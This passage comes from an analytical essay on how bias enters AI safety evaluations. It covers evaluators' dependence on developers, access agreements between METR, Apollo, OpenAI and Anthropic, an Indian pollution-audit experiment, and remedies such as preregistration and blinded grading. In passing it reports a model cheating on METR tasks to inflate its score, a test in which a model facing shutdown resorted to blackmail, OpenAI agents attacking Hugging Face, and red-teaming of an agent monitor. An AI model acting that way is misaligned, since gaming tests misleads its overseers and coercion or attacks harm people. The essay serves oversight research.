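The superforecasters' four misses illustrate the problem. All four outcomes depend heavily on the general pace of AI progress. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one surprise caused them all, that chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave any of the four. A 2.3% event is unusual, but it happens to careful forecasters too. The misses therefore show that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but they are much weaker evidence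 of a lasting bias than four separate failures would be.

It is fairer to judge these assumptions by the evidence available at the time than by what happened later. Even so, the assumption that danger begins at release was weak, because METR had described its flaws a year and a half before the incidents of 2026. Test developers could also have used trends that were already public to predict roughly when they would run out of hard tasks. The laboratory forecasters have a better excuse, because earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or covered only short tasks, and even the trial's own pilot tests had made the work look easier than it was.

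Ratings can also change for good reason. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi adds that the company made the same change to a February rating. New incidents justify a new rating for August, but they show that the February rating was a mistake only if they exposed a weakness that Anthropic could have found in February.

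### Expiry dates, predictions and retesting

Evaluators can put an expiry date on a conclusion, so that nobody cites it after the conditions have changed. The formula for the life of a test also works here. METR considered a time horizon of 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying when it cleared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table shows how long a developer's newest models would stay below that limit:

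| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (best estimate) | 20 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 5 h 50 min (top of the interval) | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |

An evaluator could defend any expiry date from five to 20 months away. The table assumes steady progress, which is itself an assumption of its time. A conclusion therefore also needs conditions that end it early, such as a new model with an unexpectedly high score or a new tool that greatly improves existing models.

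Dated predictions make it harder to reinterpret a belief after the event. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants started work, so readers can see how far off their planned success rates were. A group of evaluators could do this routinely. If it made 20 predictions with 90% confidence in each, it should expect about two to be wrong. Six or more would be wrong only about 1% of the time if the confidence were justified and the outcomes were independent. If the group made few predictions, or if the outcomes all depended on the pace of AI progress, it would take years to learn anything from the record.

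Scheduled retesting catches changes in models, but frequent tests leave less time to make each one thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It kept a rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute also triggers an assessment. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 over a three-month interval and 2.8 over a six-month one.

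Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered models up to 15 July. thezvi writes that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Evaluators can repeat a test without re-examining the assumption behind it. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic went beyond repeating tests and committed to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds each time it moved to a new set of safeguards. This ties the review to progress in AI, but an assumption can also fail between safeguard upgrades.

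Developers can also ask reviewers to attack the threat model. In its August report, Anthropic lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time. thezvi objects that addressing eight anticipated routes gives little assurance about any that Anthropic missed. The risk rating supports this objection, since Anthropic raised it in response to cybersecurity incidents and had not designed its list around hacking.

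A developer could estimate how many routes its list misses by asking outsiders to write their own list before seeing the company's. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. For example, if the developer lists eight routes, outsiders list ten, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13. The two lists contain 12 different routes, so about one is missing from both. If only four overlapped, the estimate would be 20 routes, with six missing from both lists.

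The method assumes that the two groups think independently. People who work in the same field at the same time tend to think of the same dangers and overlook the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Reviewers from other fields, such as criminal investigators or industrial safety engineers, would make the estimate more reliable, but they may still share some assumptions of the period.

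## Can evaluators be independent of the companies that grant access?

Outsiders can examine a closed model in depth only with its developer's permission. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, sets the scope and the time, supplies facts that the evaluator can't check, and often reviews the text before publication. It can also decline to work with the same group again. Each of these powers can make the published results more reassuring than the evidence justifies, even if nobody lies.

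### How each step can bias the result

Bias can start with the choice of evaluator. Suppose that five competent groups would put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A developer that picked one at random would get 30% on average. If it considered the two most pessimistic groups unreasonable and picked from the other three, the average would fall to 20%. This bias can arise even if all five groups are honest and the developer sincerely believes that it has only excluded alarmists.

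The developer also decides how long evaluators can stay, and a short visit will usually uncover fewer problems than a long one. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

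A narrow scope can mislead readers in a similar way. If evaluators examine one training run and find nothing wrong, the company can truthfully report that an independent assessment found no problems, and many readers will assume it covered the whole model.

Evaluators depend on the company for facts they can't check themselves, as METR did when it relied on OpenAI's attestations about GPT-5. Even a company that answers every question honestly leaves gaps, because evaluators can't ask about a failed experiment they have never heard of. Conversations with staff can fill some of those gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

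A company may have a say in the text of an evaluator's report. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Information that a company considers a trade secret can also be what readers need to judge a risk. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarizes Reuters' reporting, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public information. The researchers said that their main conclusions stayed the same, but changes of emphasis can still affect what readers remember.

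An evaluator who angers a developer may lose access to its next model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR, which did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR also occasionally tests models after release without the developer's help, but those findings come too late to influence the release.

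### The Frontier Risk Report

METR was unusually open about these pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chain of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

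Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. For example, if ten companies took part, four had a serious problem, and two of those four left, readers would see a problem at two of the remaining eight companies, or 25%, when the true share was 40%.

The companies that stayed could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting them. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without being mentioned. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons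 between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these decisions.

METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. Companies had no right to approve the public report, though some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR also states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

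These reasons defend METR's main conclusions better than they defend the overall impression readers get. Suppose an evaluator drops five unflattering claims because each has only a 60% chance of being true. On average, three would be true, so the omissions would make the company look better than it is. Dropping flattering claims by the same standard would reduce this bias. Avoiding comparisons also makes it harder for readers to reward the more careful companies.

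METR still had far more freedom than in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that non-disclosure agreements covered all of that work and that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

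Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators' access on 15 October. It is setting up three tiers, according to CNA, a Singapore news channel. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of the text. Six METR employees are in the third tier, which adds access similar to that of an Anthropic employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. thezvi quotes the announcements at length.

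| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Duration | Publication and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Not given | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | First tier, more limited | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Not given | Anthropic must approve |
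| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, and staff OpenAI has approved | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not given | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
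| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents, and staff OpenAI has approved | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Finding and fixing problems during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

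METR has the strongest rights at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that banking regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

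Excluding model architecture could matter a great deal. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three OpenAI researchers had warned the company about possible new architectures that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR could say publicly that a redaction had weakened its report, but not what the redaction concealed.

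SecureBio faces a different pressure, because Anthropic said it would consider expanding the group's access and publication rights after the current review. Even reviewers who try to be impartial know that the company they are criticising will decide whether they get more access.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then at least know that something is missing, which they would not know if Apollo withdrew without explanation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

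Some redactions protect the public, since publishing an unrepaired weakness in full could help someone exploit it. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of attacks in October on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Outsiders can't tell whether a company redacted a finding to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment.

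OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they will provide little direct evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Of the arrangements in the table, the SecureBio arrangement addresses that question most directly, and it also has the weakest publication rights.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Von Arx objects that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less extensive than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety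 practices and commitments.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. AI companies signed that voluntary agreement in September, promising independent assessments.

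On the published terms, OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, because an ordinary employee can use Slack and doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues. The absence of common standards may explain OpenAI's caution, but the evaluators' access is still not similar to an employee's. The agreements are a clear improvement on black-box testing, because evaluators can examine unreleased models and records of how OpenAI trained them. Mother Jones, one of the harshest critics, discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations.

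Limits on conversations with employees can make an evaluator much less likely to hear of a problem. Suppose that 20 employees know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears of it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the company approves only five of the 20 for interviews, the chance falls to 41%. If all 20 are available but fear for their jobs, so that each has only a 2% chance of mentioning the problem, the evaluator's chance of hearing of it falls to 33%.

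### The October dismissals

The fear in that example is plausible. About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in a public letter, and denied that OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information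 about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers who examined their phones found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with that person.

The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. Balesni denies having shared any intellectual property, and all three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

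The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. Disappearing messages could point to a leak or to an ordinary wish for privacy, and they leave both sides with less evidence. One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far, because OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking freely, could come true whichever account is correct. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that effect without discussing the case by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators.

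### Evaluators have interests too

METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its funding comes from donations, including from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it uses large numbers of free tokens from developers, according to its website, so losing access would probably threaten METR more than losing income from any one company. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

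Apollo Research charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for a fair market price, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract, especially if it has few possible customers.

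Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has closer commercial ties. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test Anthropic's models, and Anthropic will fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet. Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

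Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which resembles consulting more than auditing.

Many people with the skills to evaluate advanced models learned them at the companies that build those models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations and partly because she expected to be more effective as an outside critic. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that former employees may still hold shares they can't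 yet sell, and that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they assessed. Either situation might lead an evaluator to give a company the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

Measures to keep trade secrets from leaking can make evaluators more dependent on the companies. The companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one. Staff might be less frank in front of an observer, and an evaluator embedded at only one company has more to lose by offending it.

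Evaluators can also have an interest in finding danger, since alarming results bring attention and may bring donations. In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming because many relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Sacks said the methods seemed designed to "grab headlines". In one much-quoted test, Anthropic researchers had a model read emails about an affair and a plan to shut the model down, then closed off its other options one by one until it resorted to blackmail.

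Aengus Lynch, who led that study, defended it as a deliberately shocking demonstration of a real risk. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in normal use. Evaluators make exaggeration harder when they state which of these two questions they are answering.

METR has repeatedly concluded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models posed a low risk of the harms it was studying, so evaluators do not always raise the alarm. Their interest in danger may influence which scenarios they build, while their dependence on access may influence what they publish about a particular company, so readers cannot assume that the two cancel out.

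### Rules for access, payment and audits

Balesni has described outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Common terms would reduce such bargaining. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. A voluntary minimum works only if evaluators turn down work that falls below it, because a developer refused by one group can still get its assessment from a less demanding one.

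In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. The paper treats the first level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. The second level, its near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth level, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

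METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than OpenAI's agreements do, because it involves broad access and covers incidents and practices. A label would show such differences to people who will never read the contracts. But the developer would still have power over access, and someone would have to decide whether an audit deserves its label.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. They also want evaluators to disclose financial relationships, and to observe a waiting period before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. A long waiting period would limit conflicts of interest but also shrink the small pool of qualified people. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could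 gain work if audits became standard. This is a reason to check the paper's argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest paying evaluators from a common fund, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the annual spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, a company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select the evaluators. They also propose rotating evaluators after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference.

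If the fund chose the evaluators, a developer could no longer favour lenient ones or withhold a fee from a critical one. This would address two of the main sources of bias. The developer would still control access to the model and the facts, and it could threaten to stop contributing to the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who ran it afterwards.

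A law that requires audits, such as Illinois' SB 315, can prevent companies from going without one. Under a voluntary arrangement like the White House Accord, a company that dislikes its evaluator's questions can end the engagement. A law can also require companies to give evaluators access, which no fund or private standard can do.

Compulsory audits do not guarantee independent auditors. American law required Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to have its accounts audited. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. An audit law for AI therefore has to specify who appoints and pays the auditor, and who decides what is confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators,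 who could then check whether the redactions had hidden a risk.

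## Which methods reduce bias, and by how much?

Researchers have measured the effect of only a few remedies for bias, and some of the best evidence comes from outside AI. Each remedy also leaves some kinds of bias untouched:

| Remedy | Bias it targets | What it leaves untouched | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing successful runs for cheating | Inflated scores | Abilities the model didn't show | Measured in AI evaluation |
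| Retesting by a second team | One team's choices and mistakes | Assumptions both teams share | Individual cases in AI evaluation |
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Auditors' wish to please a client | Honest errors | Measured in pollution audits |
| Blinded grading | Graders' expectations | The choice of tasks | Measured in medicine |
| Structured expert elicitation | Pressure to agree with the group | Beliefs that all the experts share | Mixed results in other fields |
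| Preregistration | Choices made after seeing the results | A badly designed test | Mainly argument |
| Held-out test data | Memorised answers | Poor elicitation | Mainly argument |

### Auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, a state in western India, had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The rules included safeguards that reformers now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification for a false report.

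In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Where plants hired their own auditor, about 29% of readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit cost, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

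The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new auditing system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits, called *back-checks*. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

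| | Plant hired its own auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | 5% |
| Average underreporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came from changed incentives. However, auditors still placed far too many particle readings just under the limit.

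Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

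The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could undermine a fixed fee with a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do less if auditors still gained customers by being lenient.

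### What carries over to AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, for example through the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. It would help evaluators who charge developers for their work, but it would do little for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees.

Random assignment works when many auditors can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of groups can test a model for dangerous capabilities, and most of them specialise, so randomly assigning SecureBio's biologists to test hacking would produce a worse evaluation. A fund or regulator, instead of the developer, could still choose between the two or three qualified groups, but under a voluntary arrangement the developer could refuse the group chosen.

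Back-checks look more promising. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, which, unlike a factory's emissions, doesn't change between visits. If the team reran 20% of the tests, it would have a 67% chance of including at least one of five misreported tests (1 − 0.8^5), or an 89% chance if there were ten.

A back-check in Gujarat came close to the truth because the engineers used standard methods to measure a physical quantity. In an AI evaluation, rerunning a poor prompt would only reproduce the same low score. Back-checks would therefore be much better at exposing false reporting than at exposing honest bias. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be even harder, because someone has to know the right answer, which would require models with planted abilities like those in the auditing game.

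The 80% reduction is a poor forecast for AI. Many Gujarat auditors appear to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. Their dependence on developers is more likely to affect the scope and wording of their reports. Plants also had a strong reason to respond to bad reports, since the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity and water. A developer that voluntarily gives evaluators access faces no such penalty. The finding that applies best to AI may be that, under the old system, certification and rotation did not keep auditors honest while plants chose and paid them.

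### Reviewing runs and testing again

One of the largest measured corrections in AI evaluation comes from people reading what the model did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which initially gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. More runs would not have removed this error, because the model could have cheated in those too.

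Reviewing successful runs alone can only lower the estimate of a model's capability, so evaluators also need to check failed runs for refusals, missing files and faulty scoring.

Retesting by a second team can reveal a bias in the test itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists such replication among the ways to confirm a developer's assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The second team should sometimes change the method, as a case from virology shows. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and found a gap between the models, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 scoring 35%.

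*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been too saturated to show the improvement. Readers who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. A second team using the same method would probably have reached the same conclusion.

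Repeating a study with the same team mainly reduces random error. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was repeating its trial of AI tools with around 40 software developers, up from 16, and had tracked about 300 tasks by late 2025. Any bias in METR's design could carry over to the larger trial.

### Preregistration

Evaluators *preregister* an evaluation by writing down the tests, the analysis and the threshold before they see any results. This limits their freedom to choose the analysis that gives the answer they expect. If they can run an analysis in 11 reasonable ways, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 43% (1 − 0.95^11).

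*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an unusually strict form of preregistration. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, thresholds and rules for excluding answers, then applied this plan to six models released later. They could not have fitted the plan to those models' results, because the models did not exist yet. The first of the six, Grok 4.20, provided the main test, and the other five showed whether the result persisted.

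Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could also register their tests and thresholds for a developer's next model before it is finished. They could keep hazardous details secret by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the plan, then use it later to prove that nobody had changed the plan.

Good elicitation requires improvisation, so a preregistered plan that forbade evaluators to improve a poor prompt would cause false negatives. Evaluators can instead register limits on their improvisation, such as how long they will work on the prompts and which tasks they will save for the final test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested during development. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one may be legitimate, but readers need to know the number to interpret the result. If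 an AI model grades the answers, researchers also commit in the template to its version and instructions in advance.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice. The method is still new in AI evaluation, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites one protocol designed for the field, PREP-Eval, as a manuscript under review. Preregistration also cannot fix a badly designed test. Anthropic could have registered its staff survey in advance and still given everyone the same coarse answer scale. Registering a threshold such as "significantly help" constrains evaluators only if they first define it as a number, or at least a specific observation.

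### Blinded grading

A blinded grader doesn't know which model or which group of participants produced the work. In medical trials, assessors who know which treatment a patient received tend to report larger benefits than assessors who don't. The Active Site trial used blinded grading in its laboratory.

Evaluators could blind the graders of written answers by removing the models' names and mixing in answers from human experts and older models. Graders might still recognise a model's style, and blinding doesn't fix poor questions. The person who decides whether a score crosses the threshold also usually has to know which model produced it.

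An AI grader needs a different check. The network recommends comparing its verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. This can turn an unknown bias into one that evaluators can correct. Suppose that the grader accepts 90% of good answers but also 20% of bad ones. If 30% of a model's answers are good, the grader will report a score of 41%:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

Evaluators who know both error rates can correct the 41% to 30%. The correction is accurate only if the human judgements are right and the grader makes the same errors on the new model's answers as on the sample. The network also warns that automation can influence which abilities people test, because they may favour those a machine can easily score.

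### Held-out data

*Held-out data* are test questions that the model has not seen in training and that evaluators have not used to tune their prompts. They guard against false positives from memorised answers. Suppose a model would solve 40% of a test if it had seen none of the questions, but 20% of them leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 52% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4). If the model scores 40% on an equally difficult held-out test, evaluators can estimate the bias from the 12-point gap.

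In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that keeps test data away from developers. Contributors supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST aims to offer hundreds of tests eventually (NIST, 2026).

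The programme's first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, so they provide no direct evidence about weapons or hacking. For evaluating dangerous capabilities, the programme is useful as a model of how a neutral body could hold the test questions. This would help most where a developer now writes, runs and scores its own private test.

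Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from judging them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning, and suggest publishing one example question with any hazardous details removed.

### Expert panels and structured analysis

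Even the best tests leave some judgements to experts, such as whether a model's help would be "significant". In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident member to sway the others. If Anthropic had surveyed its 16 employees this way, all of them could have reconsidered their answers, not only the five who gave worrying ones.

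In other fields, Delphi panels have often been more accurate than open discussion or a simple average of opinions, although many of the studies were small and used much simpler questions than those about weapons. Other structured methods have a weaker record. For example, some intelligence agencies teach analysts to list rival hypotheses and compare every piece of evidence with each one, but in controlled experiments this technique has not reliably made analysts more accurate.

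Experience doesn't reliably correct people's expectations either. In METR's first trial of AI tools, doing the work reduced the error in software developers' estimates by less than a tenth.

Adding experts to a panel has limited value if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert's estimate has a typical error of 20 points (its standard deviation, σ), and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* experts is:

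σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging ten experts' estimates reduces the typical error from 20 points to 6.3 if their errors are independent, but only to 14.8 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand experts would leave the error above 14 points. A Delphi panel could make the remaining error harder to notice, because its members may converge without becoming more accurate.

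### What reporting standards reveal

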